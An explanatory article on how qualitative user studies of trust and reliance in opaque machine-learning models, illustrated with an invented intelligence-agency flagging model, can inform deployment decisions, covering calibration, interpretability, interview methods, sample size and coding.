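# Trust in opaque machine-learning outputs among high-stakes decision makers: how qualitative user studies can inform deployment

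## What trust in an opaque model means, and what a deployment decision needs

Machine-learning models are computer programs whose rules come from patterns in past data rather than from a programmer. Intelligence analysts use them to sort incoming reports, clinicians to estimate a patient's risk, and child-welfare screeners to help judge which calls about a child need a follow-up. Many of these models are opaque, meaning their users cannot follow how the model gets from input to output. Users still have to respond to every output, accepting some and rejecting others.

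A qualitative user study can help explain why users respond to a model's outputs as they do. Researchers interview users, observe them at work or hold group discussions, then interpret what users say and do. The findings can inform a deployment decision, which is the choice to release a system for real use, restrict it, run it without acting on its outputs, or hold it back. How much they can contribute depends on what "trust" refers to, because people use the word for at least three different things.

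### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The usual definition of trust, from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), is a person's attitude that an agent (here, a system) will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, a MITRE report by Dorton and Stanley (2024), calls this the most broadly accepted definition for AI and robotics. Vulnerability is essential to this definition. Someone who already knows the answer doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the question of trusting it doesn't arise.

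Reliance is what a person does with an output, whether they act on it, check it, or set it aside. Lee and See distinguish this behaviour from the attitude of trust and link the two in a chain. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it, as when an operator trusts a tool but has no time to switch it on, or finds that using it takes more effort than it saves. People may also have to use a system they don't much trust. Trust therefore influences reliance but doesn't determine it, so researchers can't infer one from the other alone.

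Trustworthiness is a property of the system. A system is trustworthy if it does what its users need under stated conditions. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly define a model as trustworthy with respect to a particular contract if it can keep that contract. A medical classifier may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with rarer features, so the contract has to specify which kinds of sample it covers.

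A user's trust in a model need not depend on whether the model is trustworthy. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so a polished interface is reasonable evidence of a good model. But if users trust the model because of its interface, their trust would stay the same even if its predictions got worse. They call such trust unwarranted. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing how trustworthy the model is would change how much users trust it. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, and a developer with a weak model should want users to have some.

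### Why the aim is calibrated trust

An output is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. The two bad ones, accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one, have standard names, which Raees and Papangelis (2026) use in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of how people take advice from AI.

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
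|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Suppose a manager raises analysts' trust in a model, and they accept more of its outputs as a result. The analysts now accept some right outputs that they used to reject, which reduces under-reliance, but also some wrong ones, which increases over-reliance. Decisions move from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, and only the move in the top row is an improvement.

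Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 70 are correct. One analyst accepts exactly those 70. Another accepts 70 at random, which on average means accepting 49 correct outputs and 21 incorrect ones, and rejecting 21 correct ones. The first analyst makes no errors and the second averages 42, yet both accept outputs at the same rate and might well report the same level of trust on a questionnaire. This is why *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, treats appropriate reliance as two rates: how often users accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

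Calibrated trust is high where the system performs well and low where it does not. Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in the system's capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. An analyst who says "I trust it on shipping records but not on transcribed phone calls" has high functional specificity. If the model really is worse on phone calls, that analyst can better judge when to rely on it than a colleague who says "I trust it about 80 percent".

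Both kinds of miscalibration have done damage. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. In *Trusted Partners*, a study of military AI, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) see the same two dangers. They warn that people lose time and efficiency when they trust capable technology too little, and that trusting limited or untested technology too much leads them to rely on it when they shouldn't.

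Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that the field has made calibration the goal for problems it doesn't fit. Judging whether trust matches performance requires knowing which outputs were right, and the decision must have fixed, known options and goals. In what they call large-world problems, the options and goals are unsettled. They imagine a hiker who takes a tool's correct advice about the shortest path, then gets hurt in a storm because the path has no shelter, which mattered more but wasn't covered by the advice.

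This objection seems correct about much of what officials decide. Whether a report mentions a weapons shipment has a correct answer, but what to do about the shipment may not. The grid still applies to the narrower task of judging answers to the first kind of question, and Benk and Sokol grant that calibration is useful there. But anyone who fills in the grid must say who decides which outputs were right and when they will know, which in intelligence work can be months later or never.

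### Opacity, and two ways around it

Lee and See list three kinds of information that trust can be based on: performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) explains that Lee and See adapted these from a theory of trust between people, based on ability, integrity and benevolence, because a machine has no good intentions to judge. An opaque model hides most of the information about process, so its users have to rely on its track record and what they know about the people who made it.

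*How the machine thinks*, an article on algorithms such as spam filters and credit scores, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, the audience's technical illiteracy, and the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. A purchase contract can address secrecy and training can reduce illiteracy, but neither helps much with the opacity of a deep neural network.

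A deep neural network turns its input, such as the words of a report, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. Layer *k* computes *h*ₖ = *f*(*W*ₖ*h*ₖ₋₁ + *b*ₖ), where *h* is the list of numbers, *W* holds the weights and *b* is a set of offsets. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit the examples. An engineer with access can print every weight, but there may be billions of them, and an analyst would not find one that stands for "this source has been wrong before". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts deep networks among the functions too complicated for any human to comprehend.

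Rudin recommends using inherently interpretable models instead, which are constrained to a form people can follow. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, and which needs more than 130 factors. She reports that a model with three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. A judge can read the entire model and see that it does not use the seriousness of the current crime.

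The alternative is to keep the opaque model and add a post hoc explanation, which is a separate method's account of an output the model has already produced, such as a list of the most influential inputs. The explanation's value then depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what the model computed. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can never be wholly faithful, because a wholly faithful one would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs can mislead. In the data on re-arrest, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a rule based on race could reproduce most of the outputs of a model that does not use race, while giving a false account of how the model produces them.

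Users can judge whether an explanation is convincing, but not whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the first quality plausibility and argue that people cannot assess faithfulness because, if they understood the model, they would not need the explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who believes it shows how the model reached its prediction.

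Rudin's position is strong for tables of well-chosen facts about people or equipment, where she finds that simple models often match complex ones. Her case is weaker for free text and images, and she says that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Jacovi and Goldberg add that someone has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Researchers once made this claim about attention weights (numbers inside a language model that show how heavily it draws on each word), but later work cast doubt on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

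### Who the decision makers are

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes low-stakes from high-stakes decisions by how serious a single mistake would be. Machine learning developed around handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a single error hardly matters. In a high-stakes decision, even one false alarm or miss may be too many.

High-stakes decisions made with a model's help involve two roles. An analyst reads what the model flags and decides what goes into a report. An official acts on the report, and may never see the model or know that the analyst used one. In an intelligence agency these are usually different people, but a clinician often fills both roles.

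The official trusts the model indirectly, through the analyst. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe trust by proxy, in which an expert's opinion gives a non-expert grounds to trust a system. They point out that whether the expert deserves to be believed is a matter of trust between people, and that the expert may not be exposed to the same risk. An official can therefore be right that an analyst is careful and honest and still act on an error, because the analyst's trust in the model was badly calibrated. By then the analyst has written the wrong output into their own text, and nothing marks it as the model's.

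### Three questions behind the decision

Whoever decides on deployment needs answers to three questions, and a good answer to one doesn't supply the others.

- **Does the model work?** This concerns trustworthiness: how often the outputs are right, on which kinds of input, under which conditions.
- **Will people use it well?** This concerns reliance, and whether it follows the model's strengths and weaknesses. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues imagine a model no more accurate overall than a coin toss, but right more often on some kinds of case than on others. People who learn which kinds those are can get something out of it. An excellent model that analysts ignore gives them nothing.
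- **Can its errors be caught?** Somebody has to be able to notice a wrong output, or a missing one, before harm follows. One user whom Dorton and Stanley interviewed described a new version of a tool that no longer showed the raw data. People had relied on small signals in that data to see where the AI was missing something, and they were angry to lose them. The change took away a safeguard, whatever it did or didn't do to the model's accuracy.

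A qualitative user study directly addresses whether people will use the model well, because it examines why they accept or reject its outputs and the habits and pressures around those decisions. It only partly addresses whether they will catch errors. Users can describe the checks they make and what they need to make them, but measuring how many errors get past those checks requires counting them. Users' trust does not measure whether the model works. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that better judgment about when to trust a system can improve how people use it but does not make the system more accurate.

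Konaev and colleagues found the opposite imbalance in defence research, which had concentrated on building features such as transparency and robustness into systems and had done less to study trust in human-machine teams directly. They regard this engineering as necessary but not sufficient.

### An invented case

Consider an intelligence agency with several hundred analysts, who write for senior officials. The agency, the model and all the numbers here are invented.

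The agency is considering a deep-learning model that reads incoming reports and flags those that seem to matter. It reads 1,000 reports a day, of which 20 matter. It flags 80, and 16 of those matter. The analysts would open the flagged reports first, and on a busy day might open nothing else. The director must decide whether to give the model to every analyst, give it to one team, run it in the background while the analysts work as before, or hold it back.

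## Choosing the study method and the people to study

A user study can inform a deployment decision only if some possible finding would change it. Before choosing a method, researchers should ask whoever makes the deployment decision to write down the options, the decision date, and what they would need to hear from users to switch between options. Teams that skip this step tend to start from a question such as "Do analysts trust the model?", and a director can't decide what to do from a yes or no answer.

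In the invented agency, suppose the director leans towards giving the model to every analyst. The model misses 4 of the 20 reports that matter each day. If analysts say that on busy days they would read only the 80 flagged reports, nobody will see those four, and the director might run the model in the background instead. If they say they would still skim the other 920, giving it to everyone looks safer. The study should therefore find out what analysts will do with unflagged reports on a busy day. If the director would release the model whatever analysts said, the agency should not take up their time with a study.

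Timing also limits what a study can change. For *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (2024), Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues interviewed US Space Force operators about MACHINA, a system that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes for tracking objects in orbit. MACHINA was still in beta, so its developers could add features that operators asked for. Researchers who start after an organization has bought a system can usually influence training and rules of use, but rarely the product itself.

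### What each method can find out

The main methods differ in what researchers can learn from them and in what they cost.

| Method | What researchers learn | What they miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Semi-structured interview:** prepared questions, with follow-ups | Reasons, habits and pressures, in the user's words | Habits users don't notice, events they have forgotten | About an hour per person, plus analysis |
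| **Critical incident technique:** an interview about one remembered event | What the user saw, thought and did in a real case | Routine use | As above, and users need an event they are free to discuss |
| **Cognitive task analysis:** an interview that breaks an expert's task into judgments and cues | What information people need at each step | How often they actually use it | Interviewers who have studied the task |
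| **Workplace observation** | Workarounds, interruptions, conduct under time pressure | Users' reasons, rare events | Days on site, access to secure rooms |
| **Focus group:** several users discuss the tool together | Shared norms, disagreements, new ideas | Views people won't voice in front of colleagues | Few sessions, but many people free at once |
| **Think-aloud session:** a user talks while judging outputs | Which cues the user checks, and in what order | Quick judgments that users can't put into words | About an hour per person, plus suitable outputs |
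| **Tabletop exercise:** people in different roles talk through an invented scenario | How roles fit together, responses to rare failures | Conduct under real pressure | Half a day of several busy people, plus a written scenario |

Fitzgerald and colleagues used cognitive task analysis in hour-long interviews. Operators first described their mission and its hardest tasks. The researchers then introduced MACHINA, asked about times when operators had to improvise outside normal operations, and moved on to detailed questions, such as whether operators ever set automated alerts. The team drew up 22 requirements from the answers. One was that people must set the priorities, because MACHINA lacks the operators' knowledge of political events and changes in a commander's intent. The team might not have learned this by asking only whether operators trusted MACHINA.

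At least half of those operators were future users, though, so they were predicting what would earn their trust. When a tool is already in use, researchers can ask people what they did with it on a specific recent occasion.

People can build on each other's ideas in a group interview. Four of the operators, all from one squadron, took part in one. They used a whiteboard to draw the scheduling display they wanted, with a scrollable timeline showing successful observations in green and missed ones in red, and the drawing led them to discuss many of the other requirements.

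Focus groups can also need more participants than interviews, even when they take fewer sessions. Braun and Clarke's *To saturate or not to saturate?* cites a comparison in which eight interviews or three focus groups were enough to find 80% of the codes, which are labels that researchers attach to points in a transcript. With six people in each group, the three groups would need 18 participants, more than twice as many as the interviews.

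### How the methods distort

Interviews depend on memory, and people remember unusual events better than routine ones. An analyst may remember the day the model flagged a canteen menu but none of the two hundred sensible flags that month. Hindsight also changes memories, so someone who has since learned that an output was wrong may sincerely remember doubting it at the time when they didn't. Asking about recent events with the original report on screen helps people remember, but it can't reveal errors they never noticed. Interviews are therefore a poor way to learn about important reports that the model failed to flag.

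In a focus group, people hear each other's answers before giving their own. If a section head opens by praising the model, a junior analyst who has stopped using it has good reason to stay quiet, and a researcher may take the silence for agreement. People of equal rank hold back too, because the fourth person to speak may not want to be the only dissenter. Researchers can run separate groups for each rank and have everyone write down an answer before the discussion starts. Individual interviews are safer for anything a participant might want to keep from a supervisor, such as a workaround.

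People also behave differently when someone is watching. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after studies at Western Electric's Hawthorne factory in the 1920s and 1930s, although later researchers have disputed how much being observed affected output there. An analyst may open the full text behind every flag while an observer is present, because the rules require it, and stop once the observer leaves. The study would then underestimate over-reliance, which is a more dangerous error than overestimating it. Observers can stay long enough for people to get used to them, and compare what they saw with the system's logs from days when they were absent.

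Think-aloud sessions have a similar bias. People who have to explain each step work more slowly and perhaps more carefully, so researchers learn more about which checks they can make than about which ones they usually make. In a tabletop exercise, participants only say what they would do, often with their boss present.

### Whom to recruit

Frequent users know the model's habits best and are easy to find, but interviewing only them leaves out everyone who gave up on the model. Those people can explain why they stopped, and their reasons may apply to many future users. Novices show how people interpret the outputs before they have learned to spot typical mistakes, which matters if the agency plans to give the model to hundreds of people. Supervisors set deadlines and decide whether an analyst who overrules the model has to justify doing so. Officials who act on the output can say what they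 assume about the reports they receive.

There is some evidence that these roles need different information. Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron (2021), in *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems*, describe four roles in machine-learning projects at the European Central Bank:

- Data scientists need to see which inputs drive the outputs, so that they can catch spurious correlations.
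- Business experts, who act on the model's recommendations, need the reasons behind them, and a period in which the new system runs alongside the old one.
- Senior decision makers need the overall picture: the likely gains, the probability of errors and the damage errors could do.
- End users of the statistics need consistent quality and advance warning of major changes.

In the invented agency, these roles correspond roughly to the developers, the analysts, the director and the officials. Mougan and colleagues drew the list from their own project experience, without interviewing people in each role, so it is better treated as hypotheses for a study than as evidence.

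In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven AI practitioners, who develop such systems or manage their development, and seven people affected by AI-assisted decisions, mostly job applicants. Three practitioners put considerable weight on openness about how the development team worked, such as how it prepared the data, but none of the affected people mentioned this in connection with trust. Three practitioners also thought that explaining a recommendation could affect trust because it helps people estimate the recommendation's quality. One of the affected people said, in effect, that anyone with time to review the explanations would have made the decision themselves.

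A developer who relied on the practitioners' views could therefore put a lot of work into a kind of openness that the affected people never raised. However, the affected people had not encountered the systems these practitioners built, so part of the difference may come from the systems rather than the roles. The study also included no direct users, who in an intelligence agency would be the analysts.

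### Access, consent and who picks the names

In defence and intelligence, the pool of experts may be tiny. Fitzgerald and colleagues count eight interviewees in their text but list only seven, whose experience ranges from nine months to 40 years. Only one operator represented GEODSS, a global network of telescopes. With so few people, removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity, because colleagues could probably identify someone from their unit and length of service.

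Security rules also affect what researchers can collect. One of the Space Force sites did not allow recording, so the team relied on handwritten notes. Three researchers attended each interview; one led while the others took notes and suggested follow-up questions. Researchers without clearance may not be able to see the outputs participants are discussing, while cleared insiders may know the participants or work for the same managers. Either kind of team should agree in advance who will review the notes and what material can leave the site.

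Before consenting to a study run by their employer, analysts have to know that they can refuse without penalty, who will read the notes, and whether their manager will find out that they took part. Vereschak and colleagues let participants choose whether to allow recording, and all 14 agreed. The researchers removed identifying details such as team, company and city from the transcripts, deleted the audio after transcription, and let participants check the notes before publication.

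Whoever suggests the interviewees can bias a study. Managers will probably suggest articulate enthusiasts, and developers will suggest people who helped them test the tool. Fitzgerald and colleagues thank the MACHINA team for arranging access to users, and three of their interviewees test its new features. They conclude that the developers had worked closely with future users, which may well be true, but these interviewees were unlikely to include anyone who felt ignored.

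It is safer for researchers to draw names themselves from usage logs or staff lists. They should also invite more people than they need. Vereschak and colleagues approached 14 practitioners but interviewed only seven, because five didn't reply and two weren't available.

### How many people are enough

If a share *p* of analysts holds a certain view and researchers interview *n* analysts chosen at random, the chance that none of them holds the view is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of hearing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or 1 − 0.9ⁿ for a view held by 10% of analysts.

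| Interviews | Chance of hearing the view at least once | Chance of hearing it from at least two people |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 19% |
| 14 | 77% | 42% |
| 30 | 96% | 82% |

The last column matters because a theme is a pattern across several people's accounts, and researchers may dismiss a view they hear only once as an oddity. Sim, Saunders and colleagues (2018), in *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, use the same formula to show that researchers need 29 participants to have a 95% chance of hearing a view held by 10% of people at least once.

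The result is fragile because the formula assumes that participants' views are independent, which is unlikely if they work together or recruit one another. If the 14 participants were seven pairs of colleagues who think alike, the 77% chance of hearing the view would fall to 52%. The formula also assumes that everyone who holds the view will mention it. If only half of them do, the chance is 51%. But in a very small pool, the formula underestimates the chance. If a unit has 20 analysts and two hold the view, interviews with 14 of them have a 92% chance of including at least one of the two.

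Sim and colleagues object more fundamentally that researchers can't know how common a view is before they have discovered it. This makes the formula a poor way to calculate an exact sample size, but it can still show how likely interviews are to miss a problem. If nobody mentions a problem in 14 interviews, it could still affect a tenth of analysts, because a random sample of 14 would miss a problem that common 23% of the time.

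Researchers usually justify a sample size by "saturation", the point at which further interviews produce little or nothing new. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) describes an earlier study in which Guest and others analysed 60 interviews with female sex workers in West Africa. They found 70% of the 114 themes in the first six interviews and 92% in the first 12. Other researchers have since cited the study to justify stopping at 12, although Guest's team had warned that their participants were relatively alike, their aims fairly narrow and their questions similar for everyone.

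Guest and colleagues point out a flaw in measuring saturation this way. The total is the number of themes found in the whole study, so every study reaches 100% by its last interview, however many themes it missed. They propose comparing new themes with those from the first few interviews while the study is still running. If the first six interviews produce 40 themes and the next three add two more, the rate of new information is 2/40, or 5%. That meets the looser of the two thresholds they suggest. The stricter one requires no new themes.

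*Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi and colleagues, 2024) examines five studies of patients or health care providers, each with 30 to 70 interviews. Researchers had used 90% of their codes after 15 to 23 interviews, but new codes kept appearing until the last interview or close to it. Roughly half of these late codes applied to just one interview. A team studying patients' opinions of a leaflet can do without them, but in a study of a model that analysts depend on, the single analyst who has noticed a dangerous failure may be the most important participant.

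Braun and Clarke object to the idea of saturation, at least for the interpretive kind of analysis they practise. They argue that researchers produce themes by interpreting what people said, rather than finding them in the transcripts, so a further reading could always produce another theme. They add that studies of saturation tend to use broad, obvious codes, and that early saturation is almost inevitable if the interview questions double as the themes. A team that asks every analyst about accuracy will have a theme called "accuracy" after one interview, but it may take 15 more to realise that some analysts call an output accurate when it agrees with what they already thought.

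Braun and Clarke accept that saturation can make sense when questions are structured, participants are similar and codes are concrete. As an alternative, they recommend "information power", which Malterud, Siersma and Guassora (2016) proposed in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies*: the more relevant information a sample holds, the fewer people it needs. A narrow aim, participants with very relevant experience, an established theory, good interviews and an in-depth analysis of a few people reduce the number required. Sim and colleagues reply that these factors affect one another and work differently in different kinds of study. Researchers can use information power to justify a larger or smaller sample, but not to calculate an exact size.

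The critics of saturation give similar practical advice. Sim and colleagues suggest stating a provisional upper limit on sample size, and Braun and Clarke suggest a provisional range. Both would have researchers settle the final number after seeing what the interviews contain. A director can budget from that, provided the team also specifies in the plan how it will decide when to stop.

### A plan for the invented agency

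Suppose 60 of the agency's analysts have had a trial version of the model for three months, and the director must decide in eight weeks. The researchers plan to study 14 analysts.

| Group | Number | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model most days | 5 | What do they check before accepting a flag, and what happens to the unflagged reports? |
| Tried it and stopped | 5 | What made them stop, and what do they do instead? |
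| Have never used it | 4 | Can they tell a good flag from a bad one without experience? |

The researchers draw names at random within each group, using the trial's logs for the first two groups and the staff list for the third. They invite 28 people because many will decline. Managers and developers don't see the list. Because small groups are treated the same as large ones, the 14 participants aren't a random sample of all analysts and can't be used to estimate percentages for the agency. With five participants who stopped, the team has a 97% chance of hearing a reason shared by half of all such people, but only a 41% chance of hearing one shared by a tenth.

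Each of the ten analysts who have used the model gives a one-hour interview about real outputs that they accepted or set aside. The four novices do think-aloud sessions on old reports for which the agency knows the right answers. Two researchers attend every session, so the 14 sessions take 28 hours of their time, not counting analysis. One researcher also spends four mornings watching analysts work, including at least one busy morning, because the director's choice depends on what happens to unflagged reports when analysts are under pressure.

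The researchers interview three supervisors and three officials separately, with different questions, and don't count them among the 14. They don't hold a focus group because analysts may be reluctant to admit in front of colleagues that they skip checks. Near the end of the study, two analysts, a supervisor and an official take part in a tabletop exercise in which the model has missed a report and the official has already acted without the report.

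The team provisionally plans to study 14 to 20 analysts. After the fourteenth, it checks whether the last three sessions added more than 5% to the number of themes found in the first six, and whether it can explain why people stopped using the model. If new themes are still appearing, or the explanation is weak, the team fills the remaining six places with more analysts who stopped using the model.

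## Asking about real outputs and coding the answers

It is better to ask an analyst about a specific output than about the model in general. Researchers could ask, "The model flagged this report on Tuesday. What did you do next?" The analyst can answer by describing events, and the researchers can compare the description with the system's log. If they ask "Do you trust the model?", the answer will probably be something like "mostly", which doesn't show which outputs the analyst accepts or what they check first. The analyst may also have been thinking about anything from the model's accuracy to the speed of its search.

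### The critical-incident script

Dorton and Stanley provide the full script for their critical-incident interviews with eight users of AI: four in national security, three in aviation and one in health care. Each interview took about 30 to 45 minutes.

The interviewer first asks the participant to think of an AI tool they work with and either really trust or don't trust, then asks whether a defining event, or series of events, caused them to gain or lose that trust. The rest of the conversation is about that incident.

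Participants next answer background questions. They say whether they had a role in deciding to use the tool, how much training they received and whether it was enough. They describe the tool's tasks, including whether it has taken over work they used to do, and how often the task comes up. They also rate how critical the task is from 1 to 10, where 1 means that a failure has workarounds or negligible effects and 10 means that it would cause a death or a failed mission. These answers help researchers interpret the story that follows, because someone who chose the tool may be inclined to defend it, and someone with little training may describe a misunderstanding as a fault.

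Most of the interview should be spent on the incident. The participant describes it and says how long ago it happened, and the interviewer asks follow-up questions as needed. "What did you look at first?" and "What would you have done without the model?" usually produce more detail than "Why?". The interviewer then returns to the script and asks whether it was clear why the AI did what it did, what the participant does differently now, and how much they trusted the AI before and after the incident.

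The last questions are retrospective. Participants rate their trust today, and those who lost trust say what they wish they had known beforehand. Those who gained trust then say what would destroy it, and those who lost trust say what would completely restore it. One drone pilot, when asked what complete trust would take, guessed a million successful flights. This answer suggests that no realistic test programme would satisfy the pilot, which a trust rating of 6 would not show.

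The trust scale needs correcting before anyone reuses it. It is labeled 1 to 10, but its lowest description is for 0. A 10 means assuming that everything the AI does is correct. That is too much trust in any model that makes mistakes, so a team shouldn't treat higher ratings as better. Ratings that people reconstruct months later are poor measurements and are mainly useful for prompting an explanation.

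### Showing participants real outputs, including errors

Because the script starts from a memorable event, it says little about ordinary days. In the invented agency, researchers could spend half of each hour on the incident and the other half on outputs from the trial's logs. For each of the ten analysts who have used the model, they look for five recent cases:

- a correct flag that the analyst accepted
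- a correct flag that the analyst set aside
- a wrong flag that the analyst accepted
- a wrong flag that the analyst set aside
- a report that mattered but that the model didn't flag

The team has to select the errors deliberately. Of the 920 reports that the model leaves unflagged each day, only 4 matter, so ten unflagged reports chosen at random would include a missed one in about one session out of 25. But deliberate selection makes errors far more common in the session than at work, and participants may become more suspicious than usual. The team therefore can't use the share of outputs that participants accept in a session to estimate the share they accept at work.

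Researchers should say at the start that some outputs are wrong and that they are studying the model, not testing the analyst. Researchers shouldn't say which outputs are wrong until the analyst has described what they did at the time, because hindsight would change the description. After revealing an error, researchers can ask what could have alerted the analyst to it. If nothing on the screen could have, telling analysts to be more careful won't help.

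The four novices, who work through old reports, should judge each one themselves before seeing the model's output, then say whether the output changes their mind. Wang, Karwankar and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis*, used this order to study a tool for collecting and labelling social media posts. Each of their 18 participants labelled at least 25 posts as relevant or not, explained their criteria, and only then saw the AI's labels. On average, participants changed 16% of the labels on which they and the AI disagreed. Nobody had established the correct labels, so the study can't show whether those changes were improvements. The agency can check whether its novices' changes are improvements because it knows which old reports mattered.

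Researchers need a written record of what participants check before accepting an output. A simple form is enough, with one copy for each output.

| What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|
| What the participant looks at, in order | Headline, then the source; doesn't open the full text |
| What they say they are looking for | "Whether it's from the port office" |
| What they do outside the model | Searches the archive for the ship's name |
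| What they decide, and how sure they are | Accepts the flag, fairly sure |
| What they say they normally do but don't do here | Asks a colleague |
| What the researcher says | "Please keep talking", twice |

The last row is there because a question like "Did you check the source?" suggests a check the participant might not have made. The form should also record when a participant accepts an output without checking anything, since a transcript of their speech may not show this.

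### A think-aloud study of researchers

Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*. They asked 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, to talk while using AI to explore scientific literature. The remote sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes, with questionnaires before and after. Participants started from a paper close to their own field and used Research Rabbit, which finds related papers through citations and similar content, to pick out lines of research. They then explored one of these lines further with Elicit, which uses a language model to summarise papers. Finally, they judged AI-generated summaries or outlines and discussed how the tools might fit into their own work.

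Eight of the study's 15 participants repeatedly verified names, publication years and citations. Some participants were more willing to trust a paper if they already knew its author's work. One compared the number of data points and the error bars in a plot with those in their own projects. Another said an AI tool had given them a citation that was probably real but unrelated to the subject. Checking that a paper exists would not catch that error, so researchers need to record both whether people made a check and what it could detect.

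Several of the quoted remarks are about past experiences with ChatGPT rather than the output on the screen. People drift into general opinions even while thinking aloud, and researchers should mark these remarks separately because they have the same weaknesses as interview answers. Gautam and colleagues also acknowledge that thinking aloud may change people's judgments. Because the tools generated their outputs live, nobody had a list of the errors in advance, so the study can describe the checks people made but not how many errors they missed.

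### From transcript to theme

Analysis starts with excerpts, which are passages that each make one point. Suppose an analyst at the invented agency says, "If it's from the port office I just put it in. If it's a phone call I open the transcript, because it once mixed up two people with the same surname." A researcher could attach the codes *accepts because of the source*, *opens the original* and *remembers a bad flag*.

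After coding two or three interviews, the team writes a codebook that defines each code so that different people can apply it the same way.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| **Code** | Opens the original |
| **Definition** | The analyst reads the full report before deciding about a flag |
| **Apply when** | The analyst does this in the session, or describes doing it on a specific occasion |
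| **Do not apply when** | The analyst says that people ought to do it, or reads only the model's summary |
| **Typical excerpt** | "I went into the transcript and it was a different Martin." |

The rule about when not to apply the code matters most, because without it the team would count good intentions as checks and underestimate over-reliance. Whenever a definition changes, the researchers have to go back to the interviews they have already coded.

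Next, they compare cases. They can make a grid with a row for each participant and a column for each code, then look for codes that tend to occur together or that differ between daily users and people who stopped. Suppose most analysts open the original for phone calls but not for shipping records. A theme here would be "analysts decide how much to check based on where a report came from", which states a pattern that could turn out to be false, whereas "sources" only names a topic.

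The team should then look for cases that contradict the theme. For example, two analysts might open every original, whatever its source. If both write for an official who often phones with questions, the team might change the theme to "analysts check less when they know the source, unless they expect someone to question them". The revised theme explains more, and it shows the director that questions from officials may affect how carefully analysts check. If the team can't explain why the two analysts differ, it should report them as exceptions.

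Gautam and colleagues grouped 23 sub-themes under accountability, transparency and trust, the same three concepts in their research questions. The headings are therefore weak evidence of what participants cared about most, and the specific checks are more informative. A director reading a study like this should ask which themes the researchers didn't expect.

Finally, the researchers can show participants their interpretation and ask what it gets wrong. Participants are good at correcting factual errors, such as a misunderstood procedure. But they can't confirm a pattern across 14 people when they know only their own case, and they may reject a pattern that is accurate but unflattering, such as "analysts skip checks on busy days". They may also agree out of politeness. The researchers can weigh objections as further evidence without automatically changing their interpretation.

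### Whether to measure agreement between coders

In codebook analysis, two people often code the same excerpts independently and measure how well they agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Suppose two coders decide whether *opens the original* applies to each of 100 excerpts.

| | Coder B applies the code | Coder B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A applies the code** | 30 | 10 |
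| **Coder A does not** | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 80 excerpts, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder applies the code to 40% of the excerpts. If they did so at random, both would apply it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and neither would apply it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

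The 20 disagreements are usually more informative than the score. If coder A applied the code whenever an analyst glanced at a summary, the definition was unclear, and the coders should revise it and test it on new excerpts.

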